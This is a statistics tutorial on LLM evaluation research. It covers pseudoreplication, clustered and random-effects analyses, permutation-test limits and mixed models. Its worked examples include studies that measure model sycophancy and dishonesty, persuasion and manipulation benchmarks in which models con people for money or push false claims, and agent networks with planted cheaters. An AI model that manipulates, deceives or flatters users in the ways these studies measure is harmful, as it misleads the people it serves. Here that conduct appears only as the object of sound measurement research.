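Studies of personality, values and bias often count repeated answers from a model as separate participants. Their designs come from psychology, where each participant usually supplies one independent set of answers. A researcher can generate a thousand sets from a single model in an afternoon, and standard software will analyze them as if they came from a thousand people.

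### One thousand completions of one model

Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, warns psychologists against counting model outputs as independent participants. In one of Lin's examples, researchers analyze 1,000 completions (separately generated answers) from one model as 1,000 participants, which makes the confidence intervals too narrow. Lin adds that completions from fresh conversations may well be independent draws from that model's distribution of answers. The interval can therefore be correct for a claim about that model, with that prompt and those settings. But the completions all share the same training and parameters, so they cannot show how answers vary between models or people.

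Suppose one model's answers on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the average scores of different models also have a standard deviation of 0.5. With 1,000 completions, the standard error of this model's average is 0.016. If we use that average to estimate the average across all models, the standard error is about 0.5, and more completions from the same model would not bring it below 0.5.

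Model answers also tend to vary less than human ones. Lin describes a significant shift in moral ratings when all the responses fall within a 0.3-point range on a seven-point scale. If the standard deviation is 0.1 and each condition has 500 completions, a shift of 0.02 points gives a p-value of 0.002, though it is only one three-hundredth of the scale.

These problems matter most when researchers use completions to draw conclusions about people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Cui and colleagues of language models with human participants across 156 published experiments. The models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also gave significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. The human studies may have been too small to detect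 some of these effects. However, the models also overestimated the size of human effects, and collecting more completions can't correct an error that every completion shares. For research that tests a hypothesis, Hullman and colleagues favor combining model predictions with answers from real participants, so that researchers can use those answers to estimate and remove the models' bias.

Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, says the independent unit should be the smallest entity that the researcher sampled or manipulated independently. That is the model in a comparison of several models, the prompt condition in a study of prompts within one model, and the session in a test of repeatability. Lin advises treating results from fewer than five models as descriptions of those models.

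### Words, leaf bags and prompts

Psychologists faced a similar problem with words long before they studied language models. A typical experiment might time 50 people as they read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, average each person's times, and test the difference across the 50 people. A significant result supports a claim about new readers of the same 40 words. If the chosen nouns are unusually familiar, almost every reader will be faster on them, and adding readers will make the p-value smaller. In 1973 Herbert Clark called this error the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, because the researcher treats a sample of words as if it were the whole language.

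Clark's remedy was to test the effect twice, once with people as the unit and once with words. Each test gives an F statistic, which here is the squared effect divided by the variance from one source. Adding the two variances gives a combined statistic:

min F′ = F₁F₂ / (F₁ + F₂).

If F₁ is 16 across people and F₂ is 4 across words, min F′ is 3.2. The test across people alone gives a p-value of about 0.0002, but the combined p-value is at least 0.07. In a language model study, prompts take the place of words, so 1,000 completions of one prompt resemble an experiment with a single word.

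Stuart Hurlbert described the same kind of error in ecology in 1984 and named it pseudoreplication. In one of his examples, a researcher wants to know whether leaves decay at different rates at two depths in a lake, and places several bags of leaves at one spot at each depth. The bags can show that the two spots differ, but not that depth is the reason, since two spots at the same depth might differ just as much. Hurlbert reviewed 176 field experiments and found pseudoreplication in 48% of those that used significance tests.

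*GYROval*, the cultural-values benchmark from section 5, cites Hurlbert's term "sacrificial pseudoreplication" for treating repeated measurements of one unit as independent. Hurlbert used the term more narrowly, for studies that have several independent units but pool their measurements and so discard the variation between units. A study of eleven models can make this mistake by pooling their outputs, even though it has the data to avoid it.

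### Seventy-seven correlations from eleven models

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models' self-reports predict their behavior. Eleven models completed four tasks: a card game that measures risk-taking, a test of whether a model changes its answer to a moral dilemma when someone disagrees (sycophancy), a test of how it handles confidence in its answers (honesty), and a word-association test of implicit bias. Each model also filled in a questionnaire about the specific behavior in each task, with scales for intention, attitude and similar constructs.

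For each model, the study correlated questionnaire scales with behavior in seven combinations of task and scale, giving 77 correlations, or cells, across all models. Each cell has about 54 observations, from 27 settings of the model under each of two policies. In the card game, for example, the questionnaire covers avoiding losses in one version and seeking gains in the other.

When the questionnaire and task were in the same conversation, the pooled correlation was +0.25, with a 95% interval from +0.22 to +0.28. Without the implicit-bias task it was +0.40, which is within the range found in people. To pool the cells, Kocielnik and colleagues convert each correlation r to

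z = ½ ln( (1 + r) / (1 − r) ),

which has a variance of about 1/(n − 3) for n independent observations. They weight each cell by n − 3, or about 51, so the standard error of the average is 1/√(77 × 51), or 0.016.

This is a fixed-effect analysis, and its standard error includes only the sampling error within cells. The interval is correct for the average of these 77 cells if the observations are independent. To apply it to other models, a reader would have to assume that every model has the same true correlation. The results rule that out, since the correlations range from −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to +0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku, two models from the same company.

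A random-effects analysis treats the models as a sample from a wider population, in which true correlations vary with some variance τ². For k models with equal sampling variance v, the standard error of the average is

√( (v + τ²) / k ).

Adding models is the only way to reduce the contribution of τ², because more observations per model reduce only v. Kocielnik and colleagues give pooled correlations for six of the eleven models, and the other five must average about +0.13 to produce the overall +0.25. A rough calculation from these values gives the models' z values a standard deviation of about 0.44, while sampling error alone would produce 0.05. The standard error of the average is then about 0.13, eight times the fixed-effect figure. The interval for the average correlation runs from about −0.04 to +0.50, with a p-value of 0.09. A single new model could have a correlation anywhere from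 about −0.65 to +0.86.

Kocielnik and colleagues report a related check in their appendix. They fit regressions with standard errors clustered by model and scale the slopes to make them comparable to correlations.

| Task and scale | Pooled correlation, fixed-effect interval | Slope, interval clustered by model |
|---|---|---|
| Card game, intention | +0.22 (+0.14 to +0.30) | +0.30 (+0.05 to +0.54) |
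| Card game, perceived control | +0.14 (+0.05 to +0.22) | +0.21 (+0.01 to +0.40) |
| Sycophancy, intention | +0.47 (+0.39 to +0.53) | +0.53 (+0.09 to +0.98) |
| Sycophancy, social norm | +0.19 (+0.10 to +0.27) | +0.17 (−0.43 to +0.76) |
| Honesty, intention | +0.56 (+0.50 to +0.61) | +0.51 (+0.15 to +0.87) |
| Honesty, attitude | +0.67 (+0.63 to +0.72) | +0.47 (+0.06 to +0.89) |
| Implicit bias, intention | −0.59 (−0.64 to −0.53) | −0.63 (−0.79 to −0.47) |

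The clustered intervals are two to nine times as wide as the unclustered ones. Six of the seven still exclude zero, so there is still evidence of a link between self-reports and behavior. But four of those six come within 0.1 of zero, and clustered standard errors tend to be too small with only eleven clusters.

### Two policies in every cell

Kocielnik and colleagues also count the cells where the correlation is significant and in the direction theory predicts. They find 41 of 77, or 53%, and compare this with the 2.5% expected by chance, which gives z = 28.5. This calculation assumes that the cells are independent, but the intention and attitude cells for honesty use the same behavior scores. Even if the calculation were sound, it would reject only the global null that no cell has a correlation.

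More seriously, the 2.5% baseline assumes that each cell contains 54 independent observations. The policy can shift both the self-report and the behavior, so the observations may form two clusters of 27 points each. In the extreme case, all the points in each cluster coincide, and the correlation is always +1 or −1. If self-reports and behavior were unrelated, each sign would be equally likely, and about half the cells would count as successes by chance.

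The real data are less extreme, and a check in the appendix shows where the problem matters. It takes the difference between the two policies in each setting and correlates these differences, which removes the average gap between the clouds. The correlation for intention in the card game rises from 0.22 to 0.46, so it does not depend on that gap. The correlation for sycophancy falls from 0.47 to −0.02, and the one for implicit bias changes sign, from −0.59 to +0.16. The check does not apply cleanly to honesty, because the two honesty policies are not opposites.

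This also complicates a comparison with the Big Five, a standard personality questionnaire, for which only 3 of 88 cells were significant. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that specific questions predict behavior better than broad ones. But the Big Five questions never mention the policies, so the scores can't form two clusters, which may partly explain the difference between the questionnaires.

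### An average that describes few of the models

A pooled correlation can also hide which models produce it. When the questionnaire and the honesty task were in separate conversations, the pooled correlation between attitude and behavior across eleven models was +0.53. Three models had correlations of 0.86 or more, and seven had 0.15 or less. The fixed-effect interval would run from about 0.47 to 0.59, and the correlations for at least ten of the models fall outside it.

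Kocielnik and colleagues gave the models personas, which reduced this correlation to +0.38 (p < 0.001). A regression with errors clustered by model found a change of only −0.01 (p = 0.86). Part of the discrepancy comes from the z scale, which stretches differences between high correlations. A fall from 0.97 to 0.79 counts as 1.02 on that scale, while a fall from 0.18 to 0 counts as 0.18. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that personas weakened the link mainly in models where it had been strong, so the finding is about three models.

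For sycophancy, the paper reports that personas raised the correlation by 0.16, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.32 and a p-value below 0.01. A 95% interval that ends at zero corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05, so the two figures can't come from the same calculation. The p-value matches the fixed-effect standard error. Resampling the eleven models instead gives an interval from −0.05 to 0.35.

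### Personas crossed with questions

Accounting for dependence can also leave a study's conclusions unchanged. *Framing the Narrative*, the study of ideological adaptation from section 5, tested ten models on ten political topics in up to three countries each, giving 23 topic-country combinations. One experiment changed only loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Another used statements or questions built on opposing premises. The researchers averaged the answers within each combination before testing, so each test used 23 paired differences instead of about 1,150 separate answers.

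All 40 tests, covering ten models, two answer formats and two kinds of framing, were significant. But the 23 differences are not fully independent, because a model whose answers change a lot with the wording about the war in Gaza in one country's version will probably show a similar change in another's. With errors clustered by topic, 38 tests remained significant. The other two were for premises in multiple-choice answers, where the p-value rose from 0.017 to 0.10 for Command A and from 0.022 to 0.16 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. These changes imply standard errors about 1.4 to 1.8 times as large. An increase of that size matters little for most of the results, because 34 of the 40 effects were more than five standard errors from zero before the correction.

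The two-way clustering described in section 5 applies to the study's experiment with user biographies. Each of the 2,700 biographies appears with each of the 116 survey questions, so a model could give 313,200 answers, each belonging to both a biography cluster and a question cluster. Clustering by biography alone would not account for the possibility that a trait such as race affects answers to some questions and not others.

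An invented example shows why this matters more for small effects. Suppose the answers have a standard deviation of 1 point, and changing the user's race in half the biographies shifts the average by 0.02 points. If all 313,200 answers were independent, the standard error would be 0.0036 and the effect would be highly significant. But if the effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error from having only 116 questions is 0.15/√116, or 0.014, so the effect is not significant. A 1-point gap between liberal and conservative users would still be about 13 standard errors from zero, even if it varied between questions with a standard deviation of 0.8.

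The published results follow the same pattern. The race and age effects that lost significance were small, while the gap between liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.61 to 1.48 points in the eight models with enough data.

In the multiple-choice premise experiment, a model that agrees with every statement appears to follow whichever side wrote it, and clustering can't correct for this. Among the seven open models, 38% of the measured gap came from topic-country combinations in which the model agreed with both sides on average. The experiment that changed only the loaded terms is better evidence that the framing itself changes a model's stance.

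### Scenarios as the unit of analysis

*GYROval* measures cultural values with scenarios that each offer two legitimate choices, and a model's score is the share of its choices that favor one end of a value scale. It tested twenty models, eleven of them also in Russian and at a second temperature. The unit of analysis is the scenario.

That suits a comparison of these twenty models, because a new version of the test would contain new scenarios. *GYROval* also warns that ranking models means treating them as clusters, and that with 11 to 20 clusters, a test at the 5% level rejects a true null hypothesis 8% to 12% of the time. The warning applies to claims about models in general, not to a ranking of these twenty.

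To check whether the ranking is stable, the researchers rank the models separately under each condition, such as each topic or language, and measure agreement with Kendall's W. For m rankings without ties, W depends on the average rank correlation between pairs of rankings, r̄:

W = ( 1 + (m − 1) r̄ ) / m.

Kendall's W is 1 when all the rankings agree. The significance test compares W with the values that random rankings would produce. A significant result rejects only the null hypothesis that the rankings are unrelated, which is weak evidence of stability. With twenty models and seven topics, W is significant at the 5% level from about 0.23, which corresponds to an average correlation between rankings of only 0.10. With two conditions, such as English and Russian, unrelated rankings give an average W of 0.5, so a W of 0.6 is only slightly higher than expected by chance.

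The size of W is therefore better evidence of stability than its p-value. *GYROval* cites a study of nine models in five contexts with an average W of 0.66, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.58. In *GYROval*'s own data, the order of the models held across roles, topics, languages and temperatures, even though scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. These results support claims about which models lean further toward one value, but not about a model's absolute position.

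### Agents that influence one another

The analyses above assume that one model's answer does not affect another's. Researchers deliberately break this assumption when they experiment on groups of agents, which are models that take actions and exchange messages. Suppose a researcher builds 20 networks of 50 agents, plants a dishonest agent in ten of the networks, and counts how many of the other agents cheat. The experiment has 1,000 agents but, by Lin's rule, only 20 independent units, because the researcher assigned the treatment to networks.

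If cheating spreads, agents in the same network will behave alike. With a correlation of 0.3 within networks, the design effect is 15.7, so the 1,000 agents provide about as much information as 64 independent ones. A permutation test like the one in section 2 can account for this by reassigning the planted agents among the 184,756 possible sets of ten networks.

A comparison between the neighbors of cheating agents and other agents in the same network is harder to interpret, because neighbors can influence each other and may cheat for a shared reason, such as receiving the same misleading message. Placing the first cheating agent at random helps show that it caused the difference, but the agents' outcomes still depend on one another.

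In a simpler design, the agents don't interact, and each sees a prewritten record of a teammate cheating. Their responses are then separate completions, so each agent can count as one observation in a claim about how that model responds to that record. A claim about cheating in general would need several models, tasks and records.

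## Eight persuasion tests: a narrow interval and a large p-value

When researchers compare methods of evaluating models, each method is a unit of analysis, and there are usually few of them. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) studied how far published tests of persuasiveness agree. One of their tables gives a narrow 95% interval that excludes zero and a p-value of 0.29 for the same quantity. Both figures can be right because they describe different kinds of uncertainty.

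### Fifteen models ranked eight ways

Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted nine automated persuasion tests to a common setup and ran each on the same fifteen models, from Llama 3.2 3B to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. When a test needed someone to persuade, they used GPT-4.1 mini. To check that each test gave stable scores, they repeatedly split its items into random halves and compared the results. They kept the eight tests with reliabilities between 0.82 and 0.99 and left the ninth, a debate task with a reliability of 0.74, out of the comparisons below.

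| Method | The model's task | What is scored | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce Meat | Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | Belief change | 80 conversations |
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a debatable claim | Belief change | 100 claims |
| False Claim | Convince a reader of a false answer | Belief change | 120 questions |
| Benign Request | Talk a reluctant person into a harmless request | Belief change | 30 scenarios |
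| Rationale | Justify choosing one argument over another | Argument | 20 debate topics |
| Rewrite Text | Make a text more persuasive | Argument | 230 texts |
| MakeMePay | Play a con artist asking for money | Behavior | 250 conversations |
| MakeMeSay | Get someone to say a secret word unawares | Behavior | 50 words |

The methods use different scales, so the study compares how they rank the models. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The average correlation across the 28 pairs of the eight methods was only 0.25. Correcting for noise in the scores raised it to 0.29.

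The study attributes part of the disagreement to refusals. Some of the more capable models refuse to manipulate, which lowers their scores on those tasks however persuasive they are. The five methods that involve rational persuasion had an average correlation of 0.56 with one another. The three manipulation methods (False Claim, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay) had an average correlation of 0.03 with one another and 0.06 with the other five.

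### Eighteen ways to group the methods

Dementaviciute and colleagues grouped the eight methods in eighteen ways to find out which design features are associated with agreement between methods. For each grouping, they calculated the average correlation between methods in the same group, then subtracted the average between methods in different groups. A positive gap means that methods sharing a feature agree more.

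Grouping the methods by what they score gives one group of four and two groups of two. The average correlation is 0.13 within groups and 0.30 between them, a gap of −0.17. Methods that score the same kind of thing therefore correlate less on average than methods that score different things. The next table shows this grouping and four others.

| Grouping | Group sizes | Gap | 95% interval | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
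|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is scored | 4, 2, 2 | −0.17 | −0.22 to −0.11 | 0.29 | 0.98 |
| Dialogue or dataset | 6, 2 | −0.21 | −0.23 to −0.11 | 0.32 | 0.99 |
| Relative or absolute score | 4, 4 | +0.19 | +0.08 to +0.25 | 0.029 | 0.32 |
| Rational or manipulative task | 5, 3 | +0.40 | +0.24 to +0.44 | 0.036 | 0.39 |
| What the persuaded party gives up | 4, 2, 1, 1 | +0.42 | +0.34 to +0.48 | 0.021 | 0.23 |

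The adjusted p-values account for the eighteen groupings the study tried. Fifteen of the eighteen intervals exclude zero, but only four unadjusted p-values and no adjusted ones are below 0.05.

### What each procedure resamples

The intervals come from a bootstrap over items. In each round, the claims, conversations or secret words for each method are resampled with replacement, and the models' scores, the rankings, the 28 correlations and the gap are recalculated. Answers to the same item, such as the eleven paragraphs a model wrote for each False Claim question (one per persuasion strategy), stay together. The eight methods and the fifteen models are the same in every round.

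The interval from −0.22 to −0.11 therefore shows how much the gap might change if the same methods tested the same models on new items. It is narrow because each method ranks the models consistently.

The p-value comes from a permutation test, which keeps the scores and correlations fixed and reassigns the methods' group labels. There are 210 ways to divide eight methods into a group of four and two groups of two. The test calculates the gap for each division and counts how many gaps are at least as large as the real one, in either direction. A p-value of 0.29 corresponds to about 61 of the 210. The gap of −0.17 would probably recur with new items, but many arbitrary groupings of these methods produce a gap just as large.

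False Claim is a large part of the reason. Its average correlation with the other seven methods is −0.26, mainly because capable models often refuse to argue for the false claim or correct it instead. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. Scoring only the paragraphs that supported the false claim raised the average correlation to 0.38.

One unusual method can create a gap, as a simplified example shows. Suppose False Claim has a correlation of −0.26 with each of the other seven methods, and those seven all have correlations of 0.42 with one another. These values match the overall average of 0.25. If False Claim is in the group of four, it belongs to three of the eight within-group pairs and four of the 20 between-group pairs, and the gap is −0.12. If it is in a group of two, the gap is +0.12. All 210 groupings therefore have a gap of 0.12 in one direction or the other,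 whatever the labels mean. The real correlations vary around these averages, so a gap of 0.17 is not unusual.

Adding more questions would not change this. With a million questions per method, the interval would shrink almost to a point, but the p-value would settle at the share of groupings with a gap at least as large as the real one.

The interval also doesn't account for the choice of models. Dementaviciute and colleagues accounted for that choice when they estimated the average correlation of 0.25. They left out one model at a time and got an interval from 0.00 to 0.50. They report no such interval for the gaps, so the published intervals for the gaps don't show how the gaps would change with fifteen other models.

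### Twenty-eight ways to choose two methods

As with the four passages in section 2, the number of possible groupings sets a lower limit on the p-value. The real grouping is always one of those counted, so the count is at least one (*Permutation p-values should never be zero*, 2016). With N distinct groupings, the smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/N.

Comparing six dialogue methods with two dataset methods amounts to choosing two methods out of eight, which can happen in

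8! / (6! × 2!) = 28

ways. Even if the real choice produced the largest gap of all 28, the p-value would be 1/28, or 0.036. The observed p-value of 0.32 corresponds to nine of the 28, so the limit was not what kept this result from being significant. It does mean that no result could have been strong evidence. Adding models or conversations would make the correlations more precise, but there would still be 28 groupings.

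| Group sizes | Distinct groupings | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 2 | 28 | 0.036 |
| 4, 4 | 35 | 0.029 |
| 5, 3 | 56 | 0.018 |
| 4, 2, 2 | 210 | 0.005 |
| 4, 2, 1, 1 | 420 | 0.002 |

Eight methods can be split into two groups of four in 35 distinct ways. There are 70 ways to choose four methods, but choosing the other four gives the same two groups and the same gap. The smallest possible p-value for an equal split is therefore 1/35, or about 0.029. The comparison of relative and absolute scores had this p-value because its gap was the largest of any equal split. Adjusting for eighteen groupings raised the p-value to 0.32.

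A Bonferroni correction for eighteen tests would require a p-value of 0.0028 or less. Fourteen of the eighteen groupings have fewer than 360 distinct arrangements, so their p-values could not be that low with any data. The study used the Westfall–Young procedure instead, which is less strict because it accounts for overlap between the groupings.

Ronald Fisher used the same arithmetic to plan an experiment in *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (1956). A woman says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first. She receives eight cups, four of each kind, and must identify the four with milk first. There are 70 ways to choose four cups, so a guesser gets them all right with probability 1/70. With three cups of each kind, the probability is 1/20, and an experimenter who ignores results that are this likely by chance would have to ignore even a perfect score. Fisher called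 an experiment useless if no possible result would satisfy the person running it.

Ecologists meet this limit when they compare small numbers of samples. PRIMER-e's *Example*, from a guide to ecological statistics, compares animals from sites in a Norwegian fjord, with four samples per site. For one pair of sites, the difference was the largest that any of the 35 possible relabellings could produce, which gave a p-value just under 3%. A Bonferroni correction for the three pairs of sites would require 1.7%, which no data could reach with four samples per site. R Documentation's *permutations {vegan}* warns users of another ecology package that running more random shuffles doesn't help unless there are enough observations to supply new arrangements.

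Only adding more methods would lower the limit on the p-value. To reach 0.0028, a comparison needs 12 methods if it splits them into two equal groups, or 28 if one group has only two. *LLM Persuasiveness Evaluation*, an earlier review by Dementaviciute and others, covers 30 automated methods, but only nine met the later study's requirements, which included public code that the researchers could run.

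### What the study concludes

Dementaviciute and colleagues report the intervals beside the p-values in their appendix, where they say that the intervals cover sampling units "with the eight methods fixed". In the main text, they give only the p-values and call the patterns "indicative rather than conclusive". A reader who saw only the intervals might conclude that fifteen design features affect how well persuasion tests agree. But a p-value of 0.29 doesn't show that what a method scores is irrelevant, because eight methods give little power to detect an effect.

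This caution also applies to the division between rational persuasion and manipulation. Its p-value of 0.036 means that, of the 56 ways to divide the eight methods into five and three, only the researchers' division and one other gave a gap at least as large. But the gap depends on how the researchers classified individual methods. For example, they counted Benign Request as rational persuasion because
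 its goal is harmless, although it offers the model a list of manipulative strategies. Under other classifications, the gap falls from 0.40 to between 0.19 and 0.39. It also falls to 0.13 after controlling for general capability, and to 0.16 after excluding refusals. A real difference between the two kinds of task is plausible, especially since refusals could explain it, but the results from these eight methods can't establish one.

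The finding on refusals needs a similar reading. The study scores a refusal as zero. Excluding refused or empty attempts raises the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.34, a rise of 0.09 with an interval from 0.06 to 0.14. The correlation rose in all 500 bootstrap rounds. However, 0.054 of the rise comes from a single model on a single method, Claude Fable 5.1, which refused every game of MakeMeSay. New secret words would be unlikely to change those refusals, but a different set of models might change the result.

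### Six environments and 56 benchmarks

The closest earlier study had even fewer units. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested six models in six simulated environments, such as a sales conversation and a negotiation. In three environments a model could gain by distorting facts, and in the other three by misrepresenting what it would do or by taking manipulative actions. In the first five environments, they found that task difficulty affected manipulation most in the environments about facts, while instructions or incentives mattered more in the others.

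Of the 36 combinations of model and environment, 35 fit this pattern. If each were an independent coin toss, the probability of a fit this good would be about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. With errors clustered by environment, the p-value for the difference between the two kinds is 0.106. Zaman and colleagues write that the difference "survives" this test, but it is not significant at the 5% level. A permutation test could not have reached that level either. There are 20 ways to choose three of the six environments, as with Fisher's six cups, and a perfect separation in either direction would count, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10.

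The sixth environment provides better support. Zaman and colleagues registered their predictions for it before running it, and those predictions held. But this adds only one environment, so the results from six models are not six independent confirmations.

A larger collection of evaluations allows much smaller p-values. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see whether benchmarks meant to measure the same concept rank models alike. In one analysis, sharing a scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks more strongly than sharing a concept did, with a permutation p-value below 0.0001. A p-value that small requires more than 10,000 arrangements, and no grouping in the persuasion study has more than 840.

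Desai and colleagues also found that accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, ranks models more like reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks. The difference in average correlation is 0.15, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.23 and a p-value below 0.001. The interval and p-value come from resampling families of related models while keeping the benchmarks fixed. They support the claim that other models would show the same pattern on these benchmarks, but don't show how BBQ would compare with a new set of bias and reasoning tests.

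## Modelling the structure of the data: NIST AI 800-3 and HiBayES

The persuasion study in section 9 needed one procedure to vary the items and another to vary the grouping of the methods. A mixed model can include several sources of variation in one equation. It is a regression that treats some differences, such as those between items, as random draws from a population. Psychologists adopted mixed models to avoid the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy from section 8. Researchers at NIST and at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, now propose them for language model evaluations.

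### One equation for every answer

For right-or-wrong answers, the usual choice is a logistic mixed model. Let p be the probability that language model m correctly answers item i in subtask k. Then

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = aₘ + sₖ + bᵢ.

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which is 0 when p is 50%, 1 when it is 73% and 2 when it is 88%. On the right, aₘ is the language model's ability, sₖ is how easy the subtask is, and bᵢ is how easy the item is relative to its subtask. The abilities are usually fixed effects, because the analyst wants to compare these particular language models. The subtask and item terms are random effects, which are assumed to follow normal distributions with a mean of zero and variances that the software estimates.

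With only these three terms, model A has the same lead over model B, in log-odds, in every subtask. A fourth term, gₘₖ, lets each language model do better or worse in particular subtasks. The table shows what some invented standard deviations would mean for a language model that gets an average item right half the time.

| Term | Standard deviation (log-odds) | Accuracy one standard deviation below and above average | What a large value means |
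|---|---|---|---|
| Item, bᵢ | 1.5 | 18% and 82% | Some items are much harder than others for every model |
| Subtask, sₖ | 0.5 | 38% and 62% | Some subtasks are harder for every model |
| Model within subtask, gₘₖ | 0.3 | 43% and 57% | Models have different strengths |

The last row matters most for a claim that A is better at everything. With a standard deviation of 0.3, two equally able models would typically differ by about ten points on an average item in any one subtask.

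Log-odds have to be converted to probabilities to describe accuracy. If a language model's log-odds of answering an average item correctly are 1, it gets that item right 73% of the time. Its average accuracy is only about 67% across items whose difficulty has a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds, because harder items lower its accuracy more than easier items raise it.

The variances also determine the standard errors. Mandujano Reyes fitted a linear version, which predicts the score itself, to the six models and 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions from section 5. The estimated variances were 0.011 between subjects, 0.057 between questions within a subject, and 0.127 for everything else. The first two cancel when two models are compared, so the standard error of the gap between their scores is √(2 × 0.127 / 1,497), or 1.3 points. The first attempt left out the question term, which moved most of its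 variance into the remainder and raised the standard error to 1.57 points, about the same as in an unpaired comparison.

None of the variance cancels in a single model's score. For new questions in the same 14 subjects, the standard error is √((0.057 + 0.127) / 1,497), or 1.1 points. Extending the claim to new subjects adds 0.011/14 to the variance and raises the standard error to about 3 points, if each subject has the same number of questions.

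### Pulling noisy subtasks toward the average

An analyst could estimate each subtask from its own items, which is unreliable for small subtasks, or give every subtask the overall average, which hides real differences. Partial pooling is a compromise between the two. For a subtask with an observed value y and a standard error SE, a mixed model's estimate is approximately

average + w × (y − average), where w = τ² / (τ² + SE²).

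Here τ is the standard deviation of the true values across subtasks. In the invented evaluation in section 1, A's leads over B have a variance of 120 squared points. Sampling error accounts for about 22 of that, leaving 98 for τ², so τ is about 10 points.

| Subtask | Observed lead | Standard error | w | Partially pooled lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | +20 | 5.3 | 0.78 | +16.4 |
| History | +2 | 4.5 | 0.83 | +2.3 |
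| Coding | −2 | 4.5 | 0.83 | −1.0 |
| Law | −4 | 4.5 | 0.83 | −2.6 |

The estimates move only a little because the subtasks differ by much more than sampling error would produce. If a subtask with ten items showed the same 20-point lead, its standard error would be about 17 points and its estimate would drop to about 8. If the leads differed by no more than chance would produce, τ would be close to zero and all the estimates would be close to the average. Partial pooling therefore partly protects against singling out a subtask whose large lead is due to chance.

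However, four subtasks are too few to estimate τ precisely. If the true leads follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for τ runs from about 4 to 41 points. The estimate for arithmetic would be +10 at the lower end and almost +20 at the upper end. Partial pooling also assumes that the analyst has no prior reason to expect one subtask to differ from the rest. If A's developer had trained it specifically on arithmetic, it would be a mistake to pull the arithmetic result toward the results for history and law.

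Partial pooling is especially useful when the amount of data varies across items. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes to stop rerunning an item once a language model's behavior on it is clear, which leaves some items with many more answers than others. In a hierarchical model, the estimates for items with few answers then rely more on data from the other items.

### NIST's comparison of 22 language models

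NIST identifies three faults in common practice. Evaluators may rely on unstated assumptions, confuse benchmark accuracy with generalized accuracy, or quantify uncertainty incorrectly. To test alternatives, Keller and colleagues used simulations and the results of 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. GPQA-Diamond has difficult science questions, BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of reasoning tasks, and Global-MMLU Lite is multilingual.

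NIST AI 800-3 compares three methods. The first takes a simple average and calculates its standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. The second, called "regression-free", uses repeated answers to each question but assumes no particular distribution. The third fits a generalized linear mixed model, such as the logistic equation above. On GPQA-Diamond, the methods gave similar accuracies but different intervals.

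| Method | Interval for benchmark accuracy | Interval for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | Much too wide | Valid, but the widest |
| Regression-free | Valid | Valid and narrower |
| Mixed model | Not shown | Narrowest, with more assumptions |

The first two rows follow from Miller's variance formula. In the 400-item example from section 1, a simple average with one answer per item has a standard error of 2.5 points, about four times the standard error of benchmark accuracy with ten answers per item. A company that used the 2.5-point standard error to check an update on a fixed set of questions could miss a real decline.

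The mixed model's extra precision depends on its assumptions. NIST found that such models quantify uncertainty more efficiently "when well specified". Nobody knows a language model's true generalized accuracy on a real benchmark, so only simulations can show whether the narrower intervals contain it often enough. Those simulations test only the distributions researchers built into them.

NIST also uses mixed models to split the variance in scores into a part between questions and a part within them. The language models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, "Penguins in a Table" and "Formal Fallacies". On Penguins, their answers to any one question were more consistent than on Formal Fallacies, and their performance varied more between questions. With right-or-wrong scores, the second difference nearly follows from the first, because an accuracy of 83% fixes the total variance at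 0.83 × 0.17, or about 0.14, so less variance within questions means more between them.

The split shows where more data would help. Suppose the variance between questions is 0.11 in one task and 0.05 in another, and each task has 100 questions. With one answer per question, both scores have a standard error of about 3.8 points. Ten answers per question reduce it to 3.4 points in the first task and 2.4 in the second, so repeated runs help more in the second.

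The item effects provide a check on the benchmark. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were harder for the 22 language models than physics or biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to the estimated difficulties, whose medians were close to zero at all three labeled levels. NIST suggests that people and language models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people.

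Item response theory, a related approach from educational testing, also estimates abilities and item difficulties together. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied it to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. For several benchmarks, about ten questions chosen to suit each language model were enough to estimate its full score, which cut the cost by 97% to 99%. Estimating the full score accurately does not show that the benchmark represents safe behavior elsewhere.

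NIST calls mixed models "one promising approach" and says that the right method depends on the evaluator's goals and data. It more firmly recommends that evaluators choose a statistical model explicitly and disclose its assumptions.

### Three examples from HiBayES

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a Bayesian version of the same idea, with software. Before seeing the results, the analyst gives every unknown quantity a prior distribution, which describes its plausible values. The software combines the priors with the data and reports the narrowest range that contains 95% of the resulting probability. Luettgau and colleagues recommend the framework particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, where they consider conventional tests unreliable.

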